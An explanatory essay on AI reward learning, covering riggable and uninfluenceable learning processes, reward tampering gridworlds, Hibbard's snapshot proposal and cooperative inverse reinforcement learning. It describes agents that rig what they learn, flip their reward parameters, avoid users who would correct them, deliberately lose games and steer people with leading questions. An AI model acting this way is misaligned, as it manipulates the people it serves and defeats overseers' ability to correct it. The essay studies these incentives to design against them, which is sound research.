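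Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky whether "I should" needs a date. Yudkowsky replied that the fixed question behind a person's use of "should" is an initial state that includes a specification of how it changes. Ord tested this with the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to those arguments. If she changed in a way that her initial state allowed, she would have made moral progress. If an AI reprogrammed her brain against her will, it would have harmed her, and something other than "should" would then direct her actions.

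On this view, the anchor is an early state together with its own rules for change. Yudkowsky argued that the definition has to start from something already settled. He warned against defining a person's ideal values as whatever those ideal values imply they should be, because that definition "either doesn't halt, or outputs anything". An AI that scores plans by its own prediction has a similar problem. If no plan is ratifiable, its reasoning can loop forever, and if several are, it may settle on any of them.

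The rules for change create another problem. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky would distrust an AI that persuaded him only by telling him new facts. Yudkowsky agreed that there were AIs he wouldn't trust to tell him true facts, and noted that a superintelligence could search through a huge number of sequences of arguments. If Mary's target depends on the arguments she actually hears, an AI that chooses those arguments can still change it. To prevent this, the rules would have to specify in advance which arguments count and in what order.

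Several philosophers had suggested that Yudkowsky's view of moral words, which ties "should" to a fixed question, resembled rigid designation. He disagreed, arguing that words have no intrinsic power to refer. Someone who hears "numbers" and thinks of Euclidean geometry, he said, is attaching the sound to something else, not making a false claim. Commenters objected that he was using "rigid designation" in a non-standard way, since a word can be rigid even if other speakers use the same sound for something else.

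The commenters were right by Kripke's definition, but the disagreement was mostly about the label. One of them restated Yudkowsky's view in standard terms, saying that our idealised desires determine what "right" refers to, but that it refers to things like love and friendship, not the desires themselves. Yudkowsky said this sounded good to him, though he wanted a way to say it without talking about reference. The standard sense of "rigid" doesn't settle Ord's question either, because a term can be rigid across possible worlds whatever date its speaker has in mind.

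### Choices as evidence about the past

Defining the AI's goal by the programmer's past preferences seems to remove the incentive, because nothing the AI does can change what the programmer wanted yesterday. A causal decision theorist would naturally reason this way, since they judge an act by what it would bring about. Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that an option's merit depends on how likely a good outcome is in worlds that match the actual one in every fact the decision does not causally affect. The programmer's past preferences are among those facts, so they stay the same whichever plan the AI considers.

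Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good the news would be that one had performed it. Usually the two approaches agree, but they can come apart when an act and some earlier fact have a common cause. For example, suppose an AI learned partly from the programmer's own writing, so that its leanings reflect the programmer's in ways it can't trace. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the programmer weakly wanted X on the day before it started, and a 20% chance that they strongly wanted Y. It can make X, make Y, or first campaign to make people want Y, at a cost of 1, and then make Y. With invented figures for how strongly each choice indicates the programmer's past desire, the scores are:

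| Plan | Chance that the programmer wanted Y, given this plan | Causal score | Evidential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make X | 10% | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Make Y | 40% | 0.2 × 60 = 12 | 0.4 × 60 = 24 |
| Campaign, then make Y | 50% | 12 − 1 = 11 | 0.5 × 60 − 1 = 29 |

A causal agent makes X. An evidential agent campaigns for Y, even though it knows this cannot change its target, because its decision to campaign would be evidence that the programmer had wanted Y all along. An evidential agent could therefore still favour manipulation when its target is anchored to past preferences.

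Requiring ratifiability would rule out the campaign. If the AI takes it as given that it will campaign, the chance that the programmer wanted Y is 50% whichever plan it scores. Making Y then scores 30 without the campaign and 29 with it. But the requirement would not restore the causal agent's choice, because making X and making Y are both ratifiable.

Some philosophers doubt that evidential agents would make such choices. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence its choice would provide. In the example, an AI that noticed its leaning towards Y would update its estimate of what the programmer wanted before choosing, and the campaign would then provide no further evidence. This is called the tickle defence, after the inner sign the agent is supposed to notice. Critics, including David Lewis, replied that some agents lack this self-knowledge.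 An AI that can't trace its leanings to their source may be one of them. The problem is narrow because it arises only when the AI's choices correlate with the programmer's past desires in a way that the AI's self-knowledge doesn't explain away.

A much more common problem is that the AI does not know what the programmer wanted and has to find out by asking questions or watching what people do. Even if it cannot change the answer, it can choose which evidence it sees.

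## When can a learner rig what it learns, and when can it only influence it?

Choosing which evidence to look at does no harm when all of it is about one settled fact. A detective who decides which witness to interview first does not change who committed the crime. But if the rule is to charge whoever the first witness names, the detective can choose who is charged by choosing the witness.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives definitions that separate learning from this kind of steering. It studies agents that learn online, meaning they learn what to maximise while already trying to maximise it. People's answers help determine such an agent's score, which gives the agent a reason to prefer some answers to others.

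### A child asks a parent

In their main example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, once, and treats the answer as final. Let *B* be the reward function for a banking career and *D* the one for a medical career. Banking is easier to do well in, so *B* gives a reward of 10 and *D* gives 1. To keep things simple, they give these rewards whatever the child does, so all that matters is which reward function the child ends up with:

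| Environment | Child asks mother | Child asks father |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents would say "banker" | *B* | *B* |
| Mother would say "banker", father "doctor" | *B* | *D* |
| Mother would say "doctor", father "banker" | *D* | *B* |
| Both parents would say "doctor" | *D* | *D* |

Each row is an environment, which specifies how the world responds to anything the agent does. The child doesn't know which row is the real one and starts with a prior, ξ, that gives each row a probability.

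A reward-learning process, ρ, gives the probability ρ(*R* | *h*) that *R* is the correct reward function after the complete history *h*. Here a history is one question and one answer. If either parent says "banker", ρ gives *B* probability 1, and if either says "doctor", it gives *D* probability 1.

This definition is so loose that it even covers an agent that writes a goal on the ground and then adopts whatever is written there. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, explains that Armstrong considered a narrower use of "learning" but kept the broad one because people generally count "ask your programmer" as learning, even though an agent can rig that too.

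The child uses the same ρ in each of the following cases, and only the prior changes.

### Parents who agree

Suppose the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favour. The first and last rows of the table then each have probability ½, and asking either parent reveals which row is real.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, a process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η, which gives probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every *R* and *h*

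ρ(*R* | *h*) = Σ η(*R* | μ) · ξ(μ | *h*),

where the sum runs over all environments μ. The term ξ(μ | *h*) is the probability of environment μ once the agent has seen history *h*, and η(*R* | μ) is the probability that *R* is correct in that environment. The history therefore affects the target's probability only by revealing something about the environment.

For parents who agree, η picks *B* in the first row and *D* in the last. If the child hears "banker", only the first row remains possible, so the formula gives *B* a probability of 1, as ρ does. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, put the idea in terms of time, tracing any uncertainty about the right reward function to uncertainty about the world's initial state.

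### Parents who answer independently

Now suppose that each of the four rows has a probability of ¼. The child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so choosing a parent does not make either career more likely.

To define this property, Armstrong and colleagues average reward functions. For example, ½*B* + ½*D* scores every course of events halfway between the two. Let *e*(*h*) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history *h*, weighted by their probabilities:

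*e*(*h*) = Σ ρ(*R* | *h*) · *R*.

A process is unriggable if, for every history so far, *g*, the sum

Σ P(*h* | *g*, π) · *e*(*h*)

over complete histories *h* is the same for every policy π. Here P(*h* | *g*, π) is the probability that the agent will end up with history *h* if it follows π from that point. With independent parents, the sum is ½*B* + ½*D* whichever parent the child plans to ask.

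*Learning and manipulating learning* relates this condition to conservation of expected evidence, the principle that people can't expect an honest investigation to move their beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose someone has tossed a coin, and the side facing up determines an agent's goal. Before the agent looks, it has an even chance of becoming certain of either goal. If it can also turn the coin over, it can decide which goal it will "learn", and the principle fails.

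The independent parents satisfy the principle, but the process is still influenceable. To prove this, we suppose a suitable η exists and consider the second row, where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

1. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the first two rows remain, with equal probability. The process is now certain of *B*, so η's probabilities for *B* in those rows must average 1. Neither can exceed 1, so η must give *B* a probability of 1 in the second row.
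2. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the second and fourth rows remain, again with equal probability. The process is now certain of *D*, so by the same reasoning η must give *D* a probability of 1 in the second row.

The second row can't give both careers a probability of 1, so no such η exists. In that environment, the right career isn't determined until the child picks a parent.

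The report calls this case merely influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues used a game of chess to show that it can be harmful even though the agent can't make either goal more likely. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black. Normally, its goal matches its side, so as White it scores 1 if White wins, and as Black it scores 1 if White does not. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two goals without swapping the sides. It would then score 1 as White only if White failed to win.

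The agent has an even chance of getting each goal whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But it's much easier to lose a game on purpose than to win one, so the agent's best policy is to swap the goals and then lose deliberately. The average depends on how often the agent gets each goal, but not on which side it is playing when it gets it.

An agent may also influence its goal to save time. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm which of two reward functions is correct or pick one at random. If the human is equally likely to confirm either function, picking at random gives the same odds. An agent that counts both the human's confirmation and its own random pick as learning has no reason to wait, and it has a reason not to if waiting would reduce its reward.

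### Parents who disagree

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Only the second row is possible, so asking the mother leads to *B* and asking the father to *D*. The expected result now depends on the policy, so the process is riggable. The child's choice of whom to ask determines the career, and the child will ask the mother because that gives a reward of 10 instead of 1.

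An agent with a riggable process can do something stranger. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point under both reward functions:

| Action | Score by *B* | Score by *D* | Reward function the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask mother | 9 | 0 | *B* |
| Ask father | 10 | 1 | *D* |

Asking the father scores 1 point higher than asking the mother under both *B* and *D*. But the child would score asking the father with *D*, for a reward of 1, and asking the mother with *B*, for a reward of 9, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because the chosen policy is sure to do worse than an available alternative under every reward function the agent might learn.

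They proved that an agent following the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. They also proved that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy do so. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages. The proof takes two actions that lead to different expected reward functions. It then chooses new reward functions that all favour the second action by exactly 1 point, but makes the function that the agent expects to learn after the first action give much higher scores overall. The table above has this structure.

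The theorem doesn't mean that every agent with a riggable process will make such a sacrifice. Without the 1-point cost, the child still rigs the process but gives up nothing, because each reward function scores both actions equally.

Riggable processes can be hard to recognise. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. It could ask a guard at random and take the answer as correct, or it could first work out which guard is truthful and then ask that one. The second procedure is riggable, even though it sounds better. If the AI comes to expect that the truthful guard will say "cake", and death is easier to provide, it can avoid asking or force the guard to say "death". The first procedure teaches the AI something about the world, though perhaps not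 what people want, since the guard may be the liar.

### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Under a policy π, the expected probability of a reward function *R* is

Σ P(*h* | π) · Σ η(*R* | μ) · ξ(μ | *h*) = Σ η(*R* | μ) · ξ(μ),

where the first sum on the left runs over complete histories and the other two sums run over environments. The two sides are equal because an agent's possible later beliefs about its environment, weighted by how likely it is to reach them, average out to its present beliefs, whatever evidence it plans to collect. The policy π therefore doesn't appear on the right.

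The independent parents show that the converse is false, but Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial version. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history and the same probabilities for what the agent observes. The agent's best policies are therefore the same too. For the independent parents, the construction gives each environment this target:

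| Environment | Target in the new process |
|---|---|
| Both parents would say "banker" | 3/2 *B* − 1/2 *D* |
| The parents would disagree, either way round | 1/2 *B* + 1/2 *D* |
| Both parents would say "doctor" | 3/2 *D* − 1/2 *B* |

If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the parents are equally likely to both favour banking or to disagree. The average of the first two targets is *B*, as in the original process.

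But no parent recommended 3/2 *B* − 1/2 *D*, which counts success in medicine against the child. The new targets also aren't unique. They could equally well be 2*B* when both parents would say "banker", 2*D* when both would say "doctor", and 0 when they would disagree. The construction gives each environment a fixed target, but that target need not match anything anyone wants.

Sometimes, the construction also needs environments that could not exist. Suppose the parents write down their answers, the child chooses which parent to follow, and both answers are then revealed. If the mother wrote "banker" and the father "doctor", the child knows which environment is real, so its target can no longer be blended with another environment's. The target must be *B* if the child chose the mother and *D* if the child chose the father. Armstrong and colleagues therefore added twelve environments in which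 the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. When all sixteen environments are equally likely, the effects of the impossible ones cancel out, and the child has the same chance of seeing each pair of answers as before.

The uninfluenceable equivalent of the chess game also needs environments where the coin falls one way if the agent swaps its goals and the other way if it doesn't. The best policies stay the same, so the agent still swaps the goals and loses on purpose. An uninfluenceable process therefore doesn't protect against this if its environments and reward functions are artificial. Designers would need environments they thought were possible and reward functions that people might actually hold.

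In a 2021 follow-up, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong added that processes that are influenceable but unriggable are unstable, because learning something true can make them riggable. The choice between independent parents is unriggable only because both are equally likely to say "banker". Suppose the child finds the father's diary and learns that he will say "banker". Asking him has an expected reward of 10, while asking the mother, who is still equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", has an expected reward of 5.5. The child can now rig the process by asking the father.

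Armstrong illustrated a stable process with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. The ghost possesses whichever parent the child asks and answers with that opinion. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child has the same chance of hearing each answer as before. But finding the ghost's diary would equally change what the child expected to hear from each parent. Armstrong concluded that a process is uninfluenceable if it stays unriggable whatever extra information the agent receives. So if an AI keeps learning about the world, its learning process is unlikely to remain influenceable but unriggable for long.

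### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the career example on a small grid. An agent starts with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money lies one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. Reaching the money earns 10 points under *B*, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under *D*, and every move loses 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits tells it which reward function is correct. Unlike the child, the agent can visit neither parent, and then *B* and *D* keep a probability of ½ each.

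They compared an ordinary agent, which uses the learning process just described, with a counterfactual agent, whose target is what the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. They treated the mother's answer as correct when they scored both agents. The agents learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. The results came from 1,000 runs of each setup:

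| What the agent knows at the start | Ordinary agent's best policy | Its nominal score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visit mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The parents answer independently | Visit father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
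| The parents agree, but on an unknown career | Visit father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setup, the ordinary agent already knows that the mother will say "banker", but its process makes it certain of *B* only once she has said so. It therefore spends five moves going to ask her and returning to the money, while the counterfactual agent reaches the money in one. The ordinary agent sacrifices reward with certainty, because going straight to the money would save four moves under either reward function.

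The ordinary agent refuses to ask in the second setup. While it is uncertain, the money counts for half of 10, so taking it at once scores 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asked the father, it would become certain of *D* and could then score no more than 0.7. By the mother's standard, the money is worthless, so the agent's true score is just the penalty for one move, −0.1. Both parents agree here, but the process is still riggable because the agent can choose not to ask.

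When the parents' answers are independent, the ordinary agent visits the father because he is closer. It gets 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", for a nominal average of 5.2. But half the time the mother would have given a different answer, so the agent pursues the wrong career and its true score is −0.3. Its true average over the four equally likely environments is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3) ÷ 4 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

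Anyone can work out these scores by hand from the rules of the grid. The experiments show that a simple learning algorithm finds these policies without being programmed to avoid questions or to ask pointless ones. They don't show how often larger systems would do so. The loss in the third setup depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer had been the correct one, the ordinary agent would really have scored 5.2.

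### Rigidity and the agent's choices

These properties correspond roughly to the distinction between rigid and non-rigid reference. In each row of the career table, "the career my mother would name" picks out the same career whichever parent the child asks. The environment alone determines which career that is, so a process that aims at it is uninfluenceable. "The career named by the parent I ask" picks out different careers in the second and third rows, depending on which parent the child asks. If those rows are equally likely, the differences cancel out on average, and the process is influenceable but not riggable. If only one of those rows is possible, nothing cancels out the difference, and the process is riggable.

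In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with the effects of a treatment. An uninfluenceable learning process resembles a treatment that has no effect on any individual, while an unriggable one resembles a treatment that has no effect on average. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, even though it affects every patient.

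The correspondence is inexact, partly because whether a process is uninfluenceable depends on the agent's prior. When the child is sure that the parents agree, "the career named by the parent I ask" counts as an uninfluenceable target, because it picks out a single career in each environment the child considers possible. The phrase is still non-rigid by Kripke's test, since the parents could have disagreed. If the child is wrong and the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career.

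An uninfluenceable target can also differ between environments, whereas a rigid designator has the same referent in every possible world. The closer comparison is with "actually". The environment corresponds to the actual world, but it includes only how the world would respond to each choice, not the choice itself. This avoids the problem with "what the programmer actually wants afterwards". Even within one environment, η may assign probabilities to several reward functions rather than pick out one. Unriggability has no counterpart in Kripke's distinction, because a phrase whose referent varies is non-rigid even if the variations cancel out.

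A more serious difference is that these definitions concern how an agent arrives at a reward function, not what the function rewards. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gave the example of a learning process that always produces the same reward function, which measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change it, so the process counts as uninfluenceable, but the agent could still score well by drugging the teacher.

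The *de dicto* goal of giving Ann whatever she wants has the same problem. It is a single reward function, so a learning process that always outputs it is uninfluenceable, even though the AI gains by changing what Ann wants. For the goal to refer rigidly to her preferences, the process must be uninfluenceable and the reward functions it can output must be *de re*, such as one for vegetables and one for gravel.

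A riggable process can be redescribed as an uninfluenceable one. When the parents are sure to disagree, the child behaves exactly like an agent with a single, fixed reward function that gives 10 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues noted that you can't tell from such a combined reward function whether the process behind it was riggable. An observer who saw only the child's behaviour couldn't tell either.

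This ambiguity came up between Armstrong and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. Shah was defending assistance games, in which an AI and a person share a reward function that only the person knows at first. He argued that because the true reward function is fixed and the AI starts with a prior over it, an optimal policy for the game can't rig what the AI learns relative to that prior. Armstrong agreed for cases where the prior concerns something the AI can't influence. But he pointed out that an AI can start with even odds on cake and death, update on whatever the programmer says, and still be able to rig the result.

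Armstrong also argued that behaviour that looks like rigging can serve a legitimate preference. For example, a patient may want an operation only if they have consented to it, which gives an AI doctor a reason to seek that consent. To tell acceptable persuasion from manipulation, the AI would need assumptions about what counts as genuine consent. Shah agreed that assistance games leave such problems unsolved, but he thought these problems were different from rigging. That seems right by the definitions in the 2020 paper, though the distinction would not protect a patient from being manipulated into agreeing.

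Other researchers use "uninfluenceable" differently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies it to any process whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is closer to what this section calls "unriggable". Carroll and colleagues define the term by the person's preferences rather than, as this section does, by the AI's target. They call the reward uninfluenceable when no policy can make those preferences develop differently from how they would if the AI did nothing.

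A target can be uninfluenceable and still be the wrong one, so designers have to choose which fact the AI should learn. *Reward function learning*, a 2018 post that developed these ideas, describes a household robot that can ask either an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. The infant answers at random. A rule to do what the adult wants is uninfluenceable, but so is a rule to do the opposite, to obey the infant, or to cook regardless of what anyone says.

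The career example also assumes that the parents' answers exist before the child asks. In a discussion under the 2018 post, Armstrong argued that real questions about preferences are messier, because when an AI asks someone what they want, that person may learn about their preferences too, and form new ones. He doubted that anyone could cleanly separate these effects. If Ann has never thought about raised beds, there may be no answer until the AI asks.

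## How can a goal be tied to preferences the AI cannot alter?

Suppose Ann does have an answer before the AI asks. Designers then need a goal that refers to that answer, whatever she later says or comes to want. Armstrong and colleagues illustrated the problem with three instructions about an envelope:

- Maximise the reward function that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the reward function that someone will write in this envelope an hour from now.
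- Maximise the reward function that someone would have written in this envelope an hour from now if nobody had turned you on.

The instruction about the past gives the AI an uninfluenceable target, because the AI can't change what someone wrote an hour ago. The instruction about the future is highly riggable, because the AI can write the note itself. The counterfactual instruction also gives an uninfluenceable target. The AI could still write a note, but it would learn nothing from that note about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

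Designers could tie a goal to people's preferences in similar ways. They could record the preferences people have now, like a note the AI has already read. They could have the AI serve preferences it must infer from people's behaviour, like a note in a sealed envelope. Or they could have it serve the preferences people would have had without the AI.

### Rocks and diamonds

Tom Everitt and colleagues compared these designs in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, using a small gridworld. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, its reward is

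*d* · (diamonds in the goal area) + *k* · (rocks in the goal area),

where *d* and *k* are each +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so *d* should be +1 and *k* should be −1, but the agent starts with the signs the wrong way round. If it walks over the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. Two other squares stand for the computer memory that holds *d* and *k*, and stepping on one of them flips the sign of that number.

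Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks. The agent can get a reward of 2 per step by collecting the rocks, or 3 if it flips *d* and then collects everything. After a correction, it could get at most 1. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which maximises whatever reward it receives, will therefore set both numbers to +1 and collect the rocks and the diamond.

Everitt and colleagues drew diagrams of cause and effect to find out what each design gives an agent reason to influence. An agent has reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows, each leading from a cause to its effect, runs from one of the agent's actions, through that thing, to its reward. If every chain from that thing to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The presence of a chain doesn't prove that the agent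 has a reason. For example, an agent that already gets the maximum reward everywhere gains nothing by tampering.

These results concern influence as a means to reward, not side effects.

### Scoring the future by present preferences

The simplest design takes a snapshot of someone's preferences and uses it to score everything that happens later. In the notation used earlier for changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues write this "initial reward" as

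*r*(*p*₀, *e*₀) + *r*(*p*₀, *e*₁) + … + *r*(*p*₀, *eₙ*₋₁).

The person's later preferences don't appear in the formula, so changing them does not directly affect the score.

Everitt and colleagues studied a version called current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent takes a new snapshot of its reward function at every step and uses it to score all the futures it is considering. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed this in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code.

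The agent's goal can change because the snapshot is renewed. In the gridworld, the agent might push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. How the agent plans determines how it responds to the prospect of such a change.

A change-considering agent takes into account that it will later follow whatever reward function it then has. It starts out favouring rocks. If the user corrects it, it will later remove them, which scores badly by its present reward function, so it avoids the user. It also leaves the squares for *d* and *k* alone, since flipping *d* would lead it to collect a diamond that it currently counts as a loss. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would protect their goals for this kind of reason. Such an agent has a reason to stop people from correcting it, but none to talk them into wanting something easier.

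A change-ignoring agent plans as though it would follow its present reward function forever, even though it won't. The prospect of a correction therefore doesn't change any plan's score, so the agent neither avoids nor seeks out the user. If it happens to cross the user's square, it accepts the correction and starts collecting diamonds. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same idea to design agents that don't resist interruption.

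*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives an example of how this works when the thing to protect is a person. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route scores 1. The short route would score 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into a river. If the agent scores its plans as though the person will stay where they are, it gains nothing by pushing them, so it takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, the next snapshot shows a clear path and the agent takes it. Similarly, a change-ignoring AI would have no reason to persuade Ann to want gravel, but it would lay gravel if she came to want it.

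The choice between these agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the goal from accidents or to let people revise it. The training method may also affect which kind of agent results. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to produce change-ignoring agents, while some variants of SARSA, a related method, tend to produce change-considering ones.

Their conclusions about both agents need two assumptions:

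- The reward function is private, which means that it affects the world only through what the agent does.
- The reward for a state depends only on that state, and not on which reward function the agent has when it gets there.

The result for change-considering agents also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. Given all three assumptions, a change-considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. Given the first two, a change-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function.

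Privacy is the most demanding assumption when the goal comes from a person. If Ann tells the AI that she wants gravel, her saying so must not change anything else. But she may hear herself say it and order the gravel, or her neighbour may overhear and offer to help.

The main technical weakness of the change-ignoring design is that the agent doesn't prepare for its next goal. While it still favours rocks, it might push the diamond into a corner where the agent can't retrieve it. A change-considering agent does anticipate a new goal, but tries to prevent the change.

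### Hibbard's proposal

The gridworld's snapshot records two numbers, but a snapshot of what people value would be much harder to take. In 2012, Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, worked out how an AI might do it. He noticed that an AI which aimed for high ratings from people in the future would have a reason to change what they value. Let *u*(*z*, *w*) be the rating that a person as they are in situation *z* would give to life in situation *w*. If *z*₀ is the situation when designers create the AI, and *z*′ is a possible future, Hibbard's remedy was to replace

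*u*(*z*′, *z*′) with *u*(*z*₀, *z*′).

The person as they were at the start judges the future, so the AI can't raise its score by altering the judge.

To obtain these ratings, one system would first observe people and build a model of the world, including a model of each person, without taking any actions that affect them. A second system would then show each modelled person an interactive simulation of a possible future and ask for a rating between 0 and 1. Hibbard also fixed the list of people whose ratings count, since otherwise the AI could gain by creating new people who were easy to please. He acknowledged that the modelled people might misjudge a future because they would be looking at it rather than living in it.

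The goal in this proposal is less fixed than the formula suggests, because Hibbard thought the AI should redefine it periodically to keep up with people's changing values and include people born later. He warned that this carried risks. Each version of the goal would be a snapshot of people's values. His planning formula applies the present goal to all later steps, so his AI would be change-ignoring. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he stressed that the modelled values are not static. He also found it interesting to ask how people today would value futures in which their values had changed. The snapshot would include their attitudes to such changes, so if Ann would hate to be talked into liking gravel, that would count against any plan to persuade her.

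### Treating preferences as a hidden fact

A snapshot of people's preferences is only as good as the designers' knowledge when they take it. Designers can instead let the goal refer to preferences that nobody has fully described, and have the AI find out what they are.

This idea came up in an online exchange about an AI that has to make chocolate bars and learn what counts as one. The writer who posed the example argued that the AI would have a reason to adopt a definition that made chocolate bars easy to produce. A commenter replied that designers could treat the true definition, and people's true preferences, as "historical" facts outside the AI's future. The AI would then have no incentive to manipulate the definition, because its own model of the world would treat the definition as already decided. The writer agreed that this was the aim, but said most proposals for value learning did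 not achieve it.

Another suggestion was for the AI to act on its current estimate of what people want, including whether they want it to learn more. This might suit concepts that people have not yet defined well. The commenter pointed out that even then, the wish for the AI to learn more would itself have to be a historical fact.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the idea a mathematical form. It is an example of the assistance games that Rohin Shah defended. The person and the robot share a reward function that depends on θ, a number or list of numbers representing the person's preferences. The game fixes θ before anyone acts, and the robot learns about it from what the person does.

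In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At first, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely. Suppose it knows that the person makes two staples exactly when θ is below ⅓. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and ⅓, with an average of ⅙. Making 90 staples then has an expected value of 90 × ⅚ = 75, compared with 50 for making 50 of each.

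The robot can't change θ, but it might still try to steer its estimate of θ. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) noted that an agent that learns values by asking questions could choose to ask them when people are tired.

### Why a Bayesian learner cannot expect to mislead itself

Suppose the AI thinks Ann is equally likely to want vegetables or gravel. It can ask a neutral question, which she answers correctly 90% of the time, or a leading one, such as "Wouldn't gravel be less work?" The leading question doesn't change what she wants, but it can change what she says. She always answers "gravel" if she wants gravel, but she also answers "gravel" 60% of the time if she wants vegetables.

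| Question | Chance she says "gravel" | AI's belief in gravel if she says "gravel" | AI's belief in gravel if she says "vegetables" | Average belief in gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Leading, and the AI allows for this | 80% | 62.5% | 0% | 50% |
| Leading, but the AI reads the answer as if the question were neutral | 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% |

In the second row, the AI is more likely to hear "gravel" but learns less from hearing it. These effects cancel (0.8 × 62.5% + 0.2 × 0% = 50%), as conservation of expected evidence requires, so the AI can't expect either question to move its belief towards gravel.

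The AI does have a reason to prefer the more informative question. Suppose a gravel yard scores 10 if Ann wants it, a vegetable garden scores 6 if she wants that, and anything she doesn't want scores 0. The expected score is 7.2 with the neutral question and 6.2 with the leading one.

The last row shows what happens if the AI has the wrong model of Ann's behaviour. Her answers to the leading question now raise its belief in gravel to 74% on average. If the AI can also predict that she will say "gravel" 80% of the time, it will expect a score of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5.4 = 8.28 from the leading question. Its learning process is then riggable, and it will ask the leading question instead of the neutral one, although the true expected score is still 6.2.

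This requires the AI to predict Ann's answers with one model and interpret them with another. If it used the wrong model for both, it would expect her to say "gravel" only half the time and would see no advantage in the leading question. Asking the question would still bias its beliefs, but it would not be asking for that reason.

An AI could easily end up with two such models because it can check its predictions of what Ann says but never observes what she wants. Everitt and colleagues point out that it therefore can't learn from data alone how her behaviour depends on her preferences. The designers have to specify this, and the AI's conclusions are highly sensitive to their choice, which is a serious technical weakness of the design.

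### Modelling the person

A common assumption is that people act roughly rationally to get what they want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this can be wrong even when people are trying to help. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to them, and one of each is worth 1. A robot that saw two staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that saw one of each would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, accepting a loss of 0.02 so that the robot makes the more valuable batch. A robot that assumed people always make what they immediately prefer would conclude that θ was exactly 0.5.

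That error is harmless here. In a separate navigation experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot expected people to be, and it did best with an intermediate setting. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it expected perfect behaviour, it couldn't tell many different preferences apart because they would lead to the same route. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later relaxed the assumption that people are rational, but the robot still needs a model connecting what people do with what they want. That model is probably least reliable when the AI has manipulated the person, because the person's answers may then have little to do with rationally pursuing their goals.

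In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, an agent that treats the designers' intended reward function as a hidden fact goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds, provided it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy. If the gridworld also had a source of feedback that the agent knew to be untrustworthy, the agent would not learn from that source.

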